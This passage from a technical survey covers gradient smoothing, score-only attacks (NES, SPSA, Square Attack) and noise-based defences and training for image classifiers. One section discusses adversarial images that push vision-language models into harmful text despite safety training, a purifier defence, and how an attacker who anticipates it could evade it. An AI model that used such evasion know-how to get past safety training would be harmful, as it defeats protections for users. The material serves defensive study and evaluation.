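| Smoothing only (16) | 48.7 | 55.0 | 39.7 | 61.1 |
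| Both (256) | 34.8 | 47.2 | 21.3 | 53.3 |

Combining EoT and smoothing does clearly better than either alone, but uses 16 times as many gradients. Using up to 32 samples of either kind alone still fell short of the combination, but a comparison with equal numbers of gradients would need 256. If the defence draws new noise for each neighbour, smoothing also averages over the defence's randomness. That may account for most of smoothing's effect here, and would explain why EoT alone and smoothing alone nearly tie.

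Stronger attacks also closed some of the gap. VMI, a momentum attack which the previous section described as a delayed form of smoothing, beat ten-step PGD against all six defences on CIFAR-10. Adding explicit smoothing to VMI still helped. For example, it reduced k-WTA's accuracy from 46.9% to 38.9%. The comparisons don't include AutoPGD, a stronger variant of PGD that Eustratiadis and colleagues call common practice.

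They also omit an important control. They plot the loss surfaces of nine leading defences, none of which is visibly rugged, but report no attacks on those defences. If smoothing works by removing ruggedness, it should improve attacks on them only slightly for the same amount of computation.

None of these results depends on the Hessian trace. The noise is too large for the truncated formula to be reliable, and the trace doesn't exist where the loss jumps. The hill and ripple in the second section are a better model, because smoothing removes fine detail that would trap the attacker and keeps the broad slope.

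### Noise added after the attack

A defender can also add fresh random noise to the already perturbed image before the model processes it, rather than building noise into the network. If the perturbation depends on precise pixel values, the noise may spoil it.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, apply this idea to language models that also accept images. The attacker alters an image so that the model produces harmful text in spite of its safety training. The attacker's loss A(x) measures how far the output is from a chosen harmful text, so here the attacker wants a low loss. At a minimum of A, they argue, noise can only make things worse for the attacker. They assume that A is convex nearby and claim that

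E[A(x + η)] ≥ A(x) + (σ²/2) λ_min,

where η is the defender's noise and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the attacker's Hessian.

The second-order expansion instead gives an increase of (σ²/2) tr H, where H is now the Hessian of A. If no eigenvalue is negative, the trace is at least d times λ_min, so their bound is correct to second order but far too weak. Their purifier works on 256 × 256 colour images, which have 196,608 values, so with equal eigenvalues the true increase would be 196,608 times the one in the bound. If the image can change in even one direction without affecting the loss, λ_min is zero and the bound guarantees no increase, however steeply the loss rises in other directions.

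If some eigenvalues are negative, the bound can be false. In the second section's example, ten eigenvalues are 5 and 3,062 are −0.02, so the trace is about −11 and λ_min is −0.02. The noise then lowers the attacker's loss by more than 500 times what the bound allows.

The Hessian can realistically have negative eigenvalues because attacks often end at the edge of the budget. The loss there only has to be lower than at other permitted points, so it needn't curve upwards. Suppose A(x) = −x² and the attacker may choose any x between −1 and 1. The best choice is either end point, where the loss is −1. Noise lowers the average loss there to −1 − σ², which is better for the attacker.

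Wang and colleagues also use a similar inequality to explain why noise on a clean image can make a model less safe. They write that noise increases the distance from the harmful text and conclude that harmful output becomes more likely, but by their definition a greater distance should make that text less likely.

#### A purifier and a noise-trained model

Their practical defence has two parts. The first is DiffPure, an existing method that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to undo noise step by step. With only 50 to 150 steps, some disturbance remains, but its distribution looks much more like Gaussian noise than that of the original perturbation. The second is fine-tuning the model's image encoder on noisy images, using 2,000 safety examples and 4,467 general ones.

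They measured how often the models gave toxic replies to 1,200 difficult prompts. For MiniGPT-4 without fine-tuning, the rate was 34.8% with a clean image, 44.1% with Gaussian noise and 59.4% with an adversarial image at a budget of 32/255. DiffPure reduced the last figure to 45.5%, so it left the attacked model about as unsafe as ordinary noise did. Fine-tuning dealt with most of the rest:

| Fine-tuned model | Clean image | Gaussian noise | Adversarial image | Adversarial image after DiffPure (50 steps) |
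|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 29.9 | 34.5 | 70.6 | 33.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 43.6 | 42.3 | 62.5 | 43.9 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 16.0 | 16.5 | 53.7 | 13.6 |

The fine-tuned models tolerated noise but still failed against adversarial images without the purifier. At a budget of 64/255, 50 steps weren't enough for two of the models. MiniGPT-4's rate was 30.3% after 50 steps and 10.6% after 100. The experiments don't directly test the argument about the Hessian, because none of them adds plain noise to an adversarial image.

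#### An attacker who expects the noise

Wang and colleagues describe no attack that optimises through the purifier, so their results apply to an attacker who doesn't know about it. An attacker who knows about the purifier would use EoT to minimise the average E[A(x + δ + η)] over the defender's noise η, which favours perturbations that survive the noise. To second order, this objective includes the term (σ²/2) tr H, which penalises sharp minima.

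In the two-peak example from the previous section, the attacker wants a high loss. An attacker who ignores the defender's noise chooses the sharp peak and gets a loss of 0.32 instead of 1.00, while one who averages over the noise chooses the broad peak and gets 0.77. The noise provides some protection, because 0.77 is less than 1.00, but testing with the first attacker makes the defence look much better than it is.

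DiffPure should be a candidate for the remedies of Athalye and colleagues. It is random and runs a network dozens of times in a row, so its gradients may be both stochastic and badly scaled. Its output also resembles its input, so an attacker could try treating it as the identity when computing gradients and averaging the gradients over its random draws. The published numbers don't show how well this would work.

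A more recent defence raises a similar doubt. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, inject Gaussian noise into one layer of a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. They shape the noise to match the changes that attacks cause in that layer. Under AutoPGD with a budget of 0.10, accuracy was 54% with this noise and 26% with unstructured noise of the same total variance. (The "trace" that they hold fixed belongs to the noise covariance and has nothing to do with the Hessian.)

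The paper's methods section does not mention averaging gradients over the injected noise. Against Square, which uses only the model's scores, the advantage of structured noise was much smaller and appeared only at the largest budgets. Stronger noise improved accuracy against the gradient attacks but not consistently against Square. Obfuscated gradients would produce this pattern, but it could have other causes. An evaluation with EoT would help determine whether they are responsible.

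In *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022), Naseer, Khan and colleagues show that a failed attack on a noisy defence can be misleading. They added uniform noise, as large as the attack budget, to every image given to adversarially trained models. Square and another standard attack then failed, but both quickly succeeded when the attacker also used a second model to guide the search. To get more than resistance to known attacks, a defender can take a vote over the model's predictions on many noisy copies of an image and prove a robustness radius, as a later section explains.

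### Flat and smooth surfaces

An attacker who averages gradients over noisy copies of x will miss a slope that none of the copies reach. Suppose the loss is flat around x and starts to rise at a rate of 1 only beyond a distance w in one direction. The slope of the smoothed loss at x is then Φ(−w/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 0.16 when w = σ but only 0.0013 when w = 3σ. In the second case, an attacker with 16 noisy copies has a 98% chance of getting an average gradient of exactly zero, because none of the copies land on the slope.

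With many pixels, a noisy copy may be far from x overall, but its typical displacement along any one direction is still σ, so the number of pixels doesn't help it reach the slope. A larger σ would reach the slope but might blur away the features that the attacker needs.

Sometimes the loss function causes the flatness. If a defender multiplies all the logits by 100, the predicted class stays the same, but a lead of 5 for the correct class becomes a lead of 500. The cross-entropy gradient is then proportional to exp(−500), which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradients at nearby points are just as small, so averaging them does not help. An attacker can fix this by using the difference between two logits as the loss.

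Smoothing also helps little when the loss surface is already smooth, as with the exact quadratic in the second section. But a classifier with a smooth loss isn't necessarily robust. Naseer and colleagues studied defences that train with softened labels, which give the correct class a probability below 1. They argue that this training makes the loss smooth near the training images, but that adversarial examples still exist a little farther away.

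One such defence, Feature Scattering, had an accuracy of 43.0% on CIFAR-100 under ten steps of PGD and 42.0% under 100. Replacing cross-entropy with a loss based on the margin between logits lowered accuracy to 24.6%. An attack that also used a second model's logits for guidance lowered it to 1.1% in 50 steps. Against Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, the same guided attack improved on 100-step PGD by only about 2 points, lowering accuracy from 25.6% to 23.4%. Breaking Feature Scattering required a better objective, and averaging cross-entropy over nearby inputs would probably have made little difference.

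## Attacks that see only the model's scores

Many classifiers run behind an online service that returns scores for each class but no gradients. An attacker can compute the loss from the scores and measure how it changes with the image. Changing one pixel value at a time is very slow. Inception-v3 takes colour images of 299 × 299 pixels, so testing each of the 268,203 values in both directions would take 536,406 queries for a single gradient. Testing random directions instead gives a much rougher estimate from a few dozen queries, and it smooths the loss even if the attacker doesn't intend to.

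### Paired queries

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, borrowed the estimator from natural evolution strategies, NES, a family of methods for optimising without derivatives. Let L be whatever the attacker wants to raise. The attacker draws n Gaussian vectors z_i with variance 1 in each coordinate, queries the model at x + σz_i and x − σz_i, and computes

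ĝ = (1/(2σn)) Σ_i [L(x + σz_i) − L(x − σz_i)] z_i.

Each pair measures the slope along one random direction, and the sum weights each direction by its slope. The attacker then runs PGD with momentum, using ĝ in place of the true gradient.

Ilyas and colleagues tested a targeted attack on Inception-v3 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, the attacker had to make the model output a randomly chosen wrong class, so L was the probability of that class. They used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, σ = 0.001 and 50 noisy copies per step, in 25 pairs. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps. At $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the price they quote for one commercial service, the median attack would cost about $28.

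### The bias and the trace

By Stein's identity, the average of ĝ over the random vectors is exactly ∇L_σ, the gradient of the smoothed loss. Ilyas and colleagues call the estimator "unbiased", which is true for the smoothed loss. As an estimate of ∇L, it has a bias that more queries don't reduce, equal to leading order to the correction term from the second section, (σ²/2) ∇(tr H).

The quadratic term of the expansion is the same at x + σz and x − σz, so it cancels within each pair, and the trace cancels with it. A one-sided estimate compares L(x + σz) with L(x), so each measured slope keeps an extra (σ/2) zᵀHz, which averages (σ/2) tr H. The estimator then multiplies each slope by the random vector z, which makes the extra term average to zero, so it adds sampling error but no further bias. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) includes a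 one-sided estimator, ZOsignSGD, alongside NES.

One-sided estimates need only n + 1 queries for n directions, compared with 2n for pairs. If the scores are exact, pairing is worth the extra queries roughly when σ|tr H|/2 exceeds the length of the gradient. With a gradient of length 1 and σ = 0.001, the trace would have to exceed 2,000 in magnitude. If the scores are noisy, pairing also halves the variance that the noise contributes for a given number of queries.

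At σ = 0.001 the smoothing is very slight. For Inception-v3 the noise has a typical length of 0.52, about a fiftieth of the longest perturbation the budget allows. In the second section's example of a hill with a ripple, this σ would leave 99.98% of the ripple. Wu and colleagues wanted smoothing, so they used far more noise.

### The sampling error

Suppose the loss is linear, so that there is no bias. Each pair then contributes z(zᵀg), whose average is g and whose total variance over all coordinates is (d + 1)‖g‖². Averaging n of them gives

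E‖ĝ‖² = ‖g‖² (1 + (d + 1)/n),

so the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about

1/√(1 + (d + 1)/n).

For a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) and n = 100 directions, this is 0.18. For Inception-v3 with 25 pairs, it is only about 0.01.

The attack succeeds despite this partly because it takes many steps. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, found that the true gradients at successive steps of an NES attack typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Errors from independent random directions tend to cancel over the steps, while the shared part of the gradient adds up. If the gradient didn't change at all, pooling the 5,775 directions from 231 steps would raise the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients to about 0.15.

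The other reason is that a signed attack can succeed even when many of the signs are wrong. If all the slopes have equal size, a cosine of 0.18 means about 57% of the signs are right. *Prior Convictions* reports a one-step attack on ImageNet images with 20% of the signs set correctly and the rest chosen at random, so about 60% were right. The attack still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images.

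### Choosing σ

Noise in the scores causes a larger error in ĝ when σ is small, because computing ĝ involves dividing by 2σ. If each score has an independent error with standard deviation τ, the resulting error in ĝ has a typical length of τ√(d/(2n))/σ. The table compares this error with the other two for a hypothetical loss with d = 3,072, n = 100, τ = 0.001, a gradient of length 1 and a Hessian trace whose gradient has length 100.

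| σ | Bias | Sampling error | Error from noisy scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0000005 | 5.5 | 39 |
| 0.001 | 0.00005 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 5.5 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 5.5 | 0.008 |

For a single step, any σ between about 0.01 and 0.1 is suitable. Over many steps, the attacker should stay near the lower end, because averaging reduces the sampling error but not the bias. After 100 steps with similar gradients, the pooled sampling error is about 0.55, close to the bias at σ = 0.1.

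Rounding the scores has a similar effect to noise. With σ = 0.001 and a gradient of length 1, the two scores in a pair typically differ by about 0.002. A service that reports two decimal places would return the same number for most pairs, so those pairs would contribute nothing to the estimate. The input can be rounded too. If pixels run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale, so saving the noisy copy as an 8-bit image would leave about 95% of the pixel values unchanged.

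A large σ can help, because the gradient of the smoothed loss is sometimes more useful than the true gradient. On the previous section's staircase, for example, every sampled gradient is −1, which points the wrong way, but differences in loss include the jumps. Halfway between two jumps, the expected gradient estimate from these differences is −1 at σ = 0.1, because the noise hardly ever reaches a jump, but +0.97 at σ = 0.5.

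Ilyas and colleagues deliberately smooth the objective when the model returns only a label. Most small perturbations don't change the label, so they add uniform noise to the image and measure the fraction of noisy copies classified as the target class. They use this fraction as a score and estimate its gradient with NES. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images but took a median of 2.7 million queries.

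### SPSA as a test for obfuscated gradients

A score-only attack can also test a defence whose code is fully available but whose gradients are suspect. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used one such attack, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. SPSA works like NES, except that every coordinate of the random vector is +1 or −1. To leading order, its bias is also (δ²/2)∇(tr H), where δ is the perturbation size, except that each pixel's own third derivative has a smaller coefficient. For a linear loss, its sampling variance is (d − 1)‖g‖²/n, almost the same as for NES.

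The two should therefore perform about equally well, and they did. The table gives the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet images, with a budget of 2 on the 0–255 scale and at most 300 steps. The third attack, ZOO, estimates slopes one pixel value at a time, and the version tested lacked the shortcuts ZOO's designers used on ImageNet.

| Slope estimates per step | SPSA (%) | NES (%) | ZOO (%) |
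|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29 | 30 | 72 |
| 512 | 21 | 22 | 69 |
| 2,048 | 2 | 2 | 43 |
| 8,192 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

(ZOO does little smoothing of its own, and Eustratiadis and colleagues found that adding Gaussian smoothing to it lowered the accuracy of all six defences they tested.)

Uesato and colleagues first attacked a defence that compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. The compression involves rounding, which blocks the gradient. The defence's accuracy was 15% against adversarial images made for the undefended model, and SPSA reduced it to 0%. SPSA also reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, which alters each image to make it more likely under a generative model, from 75% to about 10% on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model had an accuracy of 51% under SPSA and 47% under a gradient attack, and SPSA succeeded where the gradient attack failed on only 0.2%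 of images. This is good evidence that the model's robustness doesn't come from obfuscated gradients.

The SPSA test can take 1.6 million evaluations per image, with 8,192 pairs of evaluations per step and up to 100 steps. This is feasible for a researcher with the model but not for most outside attackers. Researchers continued to use the test after stronger attacks appeared. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) used it on defences that give some training images more weight than others. These defences tended not to improve robustness against SPSA, and the paper concludes that they obfuscate gradients.

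### Using what the attacker already knows

Without prior knowledge of the gradient, NES is close to the best an attacker can do. The n directions reveal only the part of the gradient that lies in the space they span. Least squares recovers this part exactly and has a typical cosine of √(n/d) with the true gradient. For d = 3,072 and n = 100, this is 0.180, compared with 0.178 for NES. *Prior Convictions* proves a bound on the gap between the two methods, but the bound is too loose to show that the methods are close. For 100 queries on an ImageNet-sized image, it allows a gap thousands of times larger than the quantity being compared.

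Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes in real gradients, so the attacker can improve the estimate by using random vectors that are constant over tiles of 6 × 6 pixels. This divides the number of dimensions by 36. If ρ is the cosine between the true gradient and its tiled version, tiling changes the estimate's cosine with the true gradient from √(n/d) to about 6ρ√(n/d). Tiling therefore helps whenever ρ exceeds 1/6, which is roughly its value for a gradient with no spatial pattern.

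A second regularity is that successive gradients are similar. The Bandits attack from the same paper therefore keeps a running estimate v of the gradient instead of starting afresh at every step. It queries the image after small moves along v + δu and v − δu, where u is random, and shifts v towards whichever direction raised the loss more. It then moves the image along v. Each step takes only two queries.

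The table shows untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 under an ℓ∞ budget, with a limit of 10,000 queries. The averages count only successful attacks.

| Attack | Failure rate (%) | Average queries | Average on images that NES fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2 | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandits, successive gradients only | 11.6 | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandits, with tiling as well | 4.6 | 1,117 | 703 |

Under an ℓ2 budget, Bandits with both additions failed against VGG-16 more often than NES did (17.2% versus 11.6%), although the Bandits settings had been tuned only for Inception-v3.

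A surrogate model can supply even better prior knowledge. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) draws random directions biased towards the surrogate's gradient. On an Inception-sized image, a surrogate gradient with a cosine of just 0.1 with the target's is as good a guide as an NES estimate from about 2,700 random directions, which takes 5,400 queries. An attacker could also smooth the surrogate's gradient first, since Wu and colleagues found that smoothing brings it closer to the target's.

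### Random search

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) names gradient estimation and random search as the two common approaches to score-based attacks. Random search proposes a change, queries the model once and keeps the change if the loss improves. It doesn't estimate a gradient, so it has no σ to choose and no smoothing bias.

The best-known example is *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019). The ℓ∞ version starts by covering the image with vertical stripes that use the full budget. At each step it picks a random square and shifts each colour channel inside it up or down by the full budget. The squares get smaller as the attack goes on. The table compares it with two attacks based on gradient information, at a budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. SignHunter flips blocks of pixels to estimate only the signs of the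 gradient.

| Attack | Inception-v3: failures (%), average queries | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4, 957 | 1.4, 727 | 2.0, 394 |
| SignHunter | 1.0, 471 | 0.1, 129 | 0.3, 95 |
| Square Attack | 0.3, 197 | 0.0, 73 | 0.0, 31 |

Square Attack needed a median of one query against VGG-16, so its initial stripes were usually enough. Its advantage was smaller under an ℓ2 budget, where it failed 7.1% of the time on Inception-v3, compared with 9.8% for Bandits.

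Like tiling, the squares use the similarity between neighbouring pixels. When Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced them with scattered pixels and independent signs, the average number of queries against ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 401. That is still well below the 727 for Bandits, so the search rule seems to matter too. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) supports this. It used NES to choose the positions and sizes of 50 squares, a far smaller search space than the pixels, and the attack still failed on 14.9% to 29.6% of images, depending on the network.

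NES and Bandits still appear in comparisons in 2026, but on these figures they are no longer the strongest attacks. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes Square Attack as very powerful and says that the strong score-based attacks need only dozens of queries. Square Attack's success depends on the loss, however. According to *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026), the default loss, which is the margin between the correct class and its closest rival, guides the search towards the nearest decision boundary, whereas with cross-entropy the search drifts. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, consider the effect of the optimisation method under-explored, so the ranking may change.

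Random search also works better against some models with obfuscated gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues used ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2.0 on a handwritten-digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Its accuracy was 59.8% under PGD with 100 restarts, 80.1% under Bandits and 16.7% under Square Attack. Bandits relies on small changes in the image producing informative changes in the loss, which apparently didn't happen on this model. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, chose Square Attack for a similar reason. The classifiers they trained have small gradients that change direction erratically, so they needed a test that doesn't estimate gradients.

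## Training a classifier on noisy inputs

A trainer minimises the smoothed loss by adding fresh Gaussian noise to every training input while adjusting the weights. To second order, this penalises the Hessian trace at each example. Researchers knew that such noise could help a network perform better on new data before Bishop (1995) derived the equivalent penalty in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*.

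### From curvature to slope

Suppose the network has a single output f(x), the label y is a number, and the loss is L = ½(f − y)². The gradient with respect to the input is (f − y)∇f. Differentiating again and taking the trace gives

tr H = ‖∇f‖² + (f − y) Δf.

The first term penalises steep functions and is never negative. The second can be positive or negative, and Bishop warns that the resulting penalty has no lower bound, so minimising it directly can cause trouble.

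For example, suppose the label is 1 but the network outputs 0 at a training input, with zero slope and second derivative c. At a distance u from that input, the output is ½cu². The Hessian trace of the loss is −c, so the second-order formula gives a smoothed loss of ½ − cσ²/2, which training can lower without limit by increasing c. The actual average is ½ − cσ²/2 + 3c²σ⁴/8, which never falls below 1/3. With σ = 0.1 and c = 200, the formula gives −0.5, while the true value is 1.0.

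Bishop shows that, for the purposes of training, the penalty reduces to a form that contains only first derivatives and can't be negative. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian Component Explains Mysteries in Sharpness Regularization*, and Jacobsen and colleagues both retell the step. If the network fits the labels perfectly, f − y is zero at every training input, so the second term disappears and the trainer is left with

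L + (σ²/2) ‖∇f‖².

With several outputs, ‖∇f‖² becomes the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian J. The penalty is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, which adds a measure of the function's roughness to the data-fitting error. For a linear model, f(x) = wᵀx, the result is exact for any σ because Δf and all higher-order terms are zero. Training on noisy inputs then adds (σ²/2)‖w‖², which is the weight-decay penalty.

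Bishop proposed minimising the penalised loss directly as a practical alternative to adding noise. His technical report of the same year, *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, recommended explicit regularisation over noise for most applications.

### When the dropped term matters

For a general loss and outputs f₁, …, f_K, the chain rule splits the input Hessian into two parts:

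H = JᵀAJ + Σ_k (∂L/∂f_k) ∇²f_k.

The Gauss-Newton part comes from A, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The residual part comes from the curvature of the outputs. Bishop's reduction keeps only the Gauss-Newton part.

With squared loss, A is the identity and the residual part shrinks as the fit improves, while the Gauss-Newton part need not. Cross-entropy behaves differently. With two classes, let f be the correct logit minus the other one and p the probability of the correct class. Then

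tr H = (1 − p) (p‖∇f‖² − Δf).

Both parts contain the factor 1 − p, so they vanish together as the fit becomes perfect. A good fit therefore makes the residual part small in absolute terms, but not relative to the part that Bishop keeps. For the residual part to be relatively small, the logit must also have little curvature. In a ReLU network, all of the logit's curvature is at the kinks, where automatic differentiation misses it, but it still affects the loss on noisy inputs.

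The case for dropping the term looks even weaker early in training. A ten-class network that gives every class a probability of 0.1 multiplies the curvature of the correct logit by −0.9, while no entry of A exceeds 0.09. A wrong label has a similar effect later in training. If the network gives the recorded label a probability of 0.01 in the two-class case, the squared slope has a weight of 0.0099 and the curvature a weight of −0.99. Training can then lower the penalty by bending the logit so that predictions for inputs all around the mislabelled one move towards the wrong label. The curvature weights could cancel if the same input appeared many times with different labels, but an image in a training set usually has only one label.

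Training on noisy inputs is only approximately equivalent to Tikhonov regularisation, even with unlimited clean data. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly along a line, the correct output is sin(kx), and the network can represent any function. With squared loss, training on noisy inputs makes the network learn the average label for each noisy input, which is exp(−k²σ²/2) · sin(kx). Minimising the Tikhonov objective gives sin(kx)/(1 + k²σ²). For small σ, the explicit penalty flattens the wave twice as much as the noise does. At kσ = 0.5, the penalty reduces the amplitude by 20%, compared with 12% for the noise. The residual term is tiny near the best fit, but the slope penalty also changes very little when the function moves slightly away from that fit, so neither effect can be neglected while the other is kept. The equivalence is more reliable when the network has enough spare capacity to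 match every training label while its slope at those points can still vary.

Evidence from real networks supports Bishop's step more than this algebra suggests. As the second section described, Camuto and colleagues found that one second-order term, the Gauss-Newton penalty, dominated early in training. The residual part was included in the smaller remainder, so dropping it early in training did not discard most of the effect, at least in those small networks.

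### One logistic unit

The smallest classifier is a logistic unit, which computes f = wᵀx and gives the correct class a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). The logit is linear, so the residual part is zero and the trace is p(1 − p)‖w‖². With p = 0.9, ‖w‖ = 10 and σ = 0.1, the trace is 0.09 × 100 = 9 and the penalty is 0.005 × 9 = 0.045, compared with a loss of 0.105 without smoothing. Smoothing increases the loss by exactly 0.049 to three decimal places, so the formula works well here.

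The penalty depends strongly on p. The table keeps ‖w‖ and σ the same:

| Probability of the correct class | Loss | p(1 − p) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.0099 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.0099 | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

Cross-entropy, as a function of the logit, is almost flat when the classifier is confident and right, and almost a straight line when it is confident and wrong. It curves noticeably only between these extremes. Noise averages out where the loss is nearly straight, so it adds almost no penalty to confident predictions, whether right or wrong.

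According to the trace formula, a trainer could avoid the penalty by making the classifier more confident. Multiplying the weights by a constant greater than 1 doesn't move the decision boundary, but it raises p for every correctly classified input. The next table shows the effect on the input that started with p = 0.9, which lies 0.22 from the boundary, or 2.2 times σ.

| ‖w‖ | Loss without noise | Smoothed loss, trace formula | Smoothed loss, exact |
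|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.105 | 0.150 | 0.154 |
| 30 | 0.0014 | 0.0075 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 0.0000000003 | 0.00000001 | 0.055 |

About 1.4% of the noisy copies fall on the wrong side of the boundary, and the classifier misclassifies them more confidently as the weights grow. The true smoothed loss is therefore lowest at a norm of about 45, so real noise limits the classifier's confidence. The trace formula keeps falling as the norm grows because it ignores these copies. The curvature at the training input gives no information about a boundary two standard deviations away.

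### Noise on the weights

Dauphin and colleagues tested the neglected part most directly, but they added noise to the network's weights, not its inputs. The Hessian with respect to the weights splits into the same two parts, and they call the residual part the nonlinear modelling error.

Dauphin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise on the weights, with a penalty on the trace of the full Hessian, and with a penalty on the Gauss-Newton trace alone, which leaves out the residual part of the Hessian. If the residual part were negligible, all three methods should have performed alike. The Gauss-Newton penalty raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6%, while the other two helped little. The full trace penalty did about as badly as the noise, which suggests that the second-order residual term, rather than the higher-order terms, caused the poor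 results. They conclude that training should not penalise the residual part.

Their other experiments show that the residual part can nevertheless be useful. They penalised the length of the loss gradient with respect to the weights. Each training step then involves the Hessian times the gradient, so the residual part affects the direction of the step without appearing in the penalty. Without the penalty, networks using ReLU and GELU, a smooth alternative, both reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet. The penalty improved the GELU network and harmed the ReLU one. They then kept the ReLU's output but replaced its second derivative, normally zero in software, with a narrow bump around the kink. With this change, the penalty helped almost as much as it had with GELU. Setting GELU's second derivative to zero removed the benefit.

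These results show that Bishop's simplification can fail badly in a large modern network, but they don't show that it fails for input noise. Camuto and colleagues found much closer agreement when they added noise to the input and to every hidden layer. Their explicit penalty was

½ Σ_k σ_k² tr(J_kᵀ A J_k),

where J_k is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to layer k, and layer 0 is the input. They trained small fully connected and convolutional networks on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, either with noise of variance 0.1 or with this penalty. The test losses followed nearly the same course. These networks had smooth activations, so a residual part existed and the penalty left it out. The contrast with Dauphin and colleagues could come from the size of the networks, the strength of the noise or the difference between weights and inputs, and neither paper separates these.

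### Better predictions on new data

A third comparison, on handwritten digits, also favours Bishop. In *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*, Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) trained networks with one or two hidden layers and compared input noise with an explicit penalty on the Jacobian. The best noise level was σ = 0.1, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The table gives test error rates.

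| Training | MNIST (%) | MNIST in black and white (%) | USPS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.82 | 2.01 | 5.74 |
| Weight decay | 1.66 | 2.20 | 5.6 |
| Input noise | 1.33 | 1.7 | 4.85 |
| Jacobian penalty | 1.31 | 1.65 | 4.85 |
| Noise and Jacobian penalty | 1.19 | 1.51 | 4.6 |

Training with noise and training with the Jacobian penalty gave almost the same error rates on all three datasets. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, their error counts differed by two, while noise removed 49 of the plain network's 182 errors. Bishop's result would lead one to expect similar error rates, though they don't prove that the two methods learned the same function. The match may depend on the activation function, since ReLU networks seemed to gain less from noise than from the penalty.

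Rifai and colleagues combined the two methods because of a higher-order term. The fourth-order part of the expansion penalises the squared curvature of the output, the same term that kept the example with c = 200 from falling without limit. Its coefficient is proportional to σ⁴, so it is weak when the noise is small. If the trainer instead evaluates the Jacobian penalty at a noisy input, a curvature penalty already appears at second order, with a coefficient proportional to σ², and the strength of the Jacobian penalty provides a separate control over it. (Their fourth-order coefficient is too small. With one input it should be three times as large, because the fourth moment of the noise is 3σ⁴ and they use σ⁴. With more inputs they also leave out the cross terms.)

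Camuto and colleagues measured calibration as well as accuracy. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, networks trained with noise had a smaller average gap between confidence and accuracy, and made fewer extremely confident predictions. The explicit penalty reproduced only some of this improvement. This may be because, as in the logistic unit, actual noise limits the weights at points where the second-order penalty has almost vanished.

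### Random corruption and the price on clean images

Noise training most reliably improves resistance to noise. When Camuto and colleagues added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to test images, accuracy fell most slowly for networks trained with noise at every layer or with the explicit penalty. Training with noise on the input alone helped less. In the formula, a layer near the output appears in the Jacobians of all the layers before it and so is penalized repeatedly, which may explain the difference.

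Such resistance can come with lower accuracy on clean images. Levi, Bloch and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning*, trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, with input noise of scale 0.4. The networks performed well on images corrupted at that strength but did significantly worse on clean images than networks trained by their own method, which feeds random numbers into the network through extra connections with trainable weights. Training can shrink these weights to weaken the noise, which it can't do when the noise is already mixed into the image.

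Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) give the most detailed figures on this trade-off in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 with one noisy pass through the data after every five clean ones. During the noisy passes, they rescaled each update, usually to 0.4 times the typical size of the clean gradient. They measured the error on clean test images and the average error over 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths.

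| Training | Clean error (%) | Corruption error (%) | Corruption error without noise types (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 25.7 | 52.6 | 47.1 |
| Gaussian noise, updates scaled to 0.4 | 24.9 | 47.5 | 43.2 |
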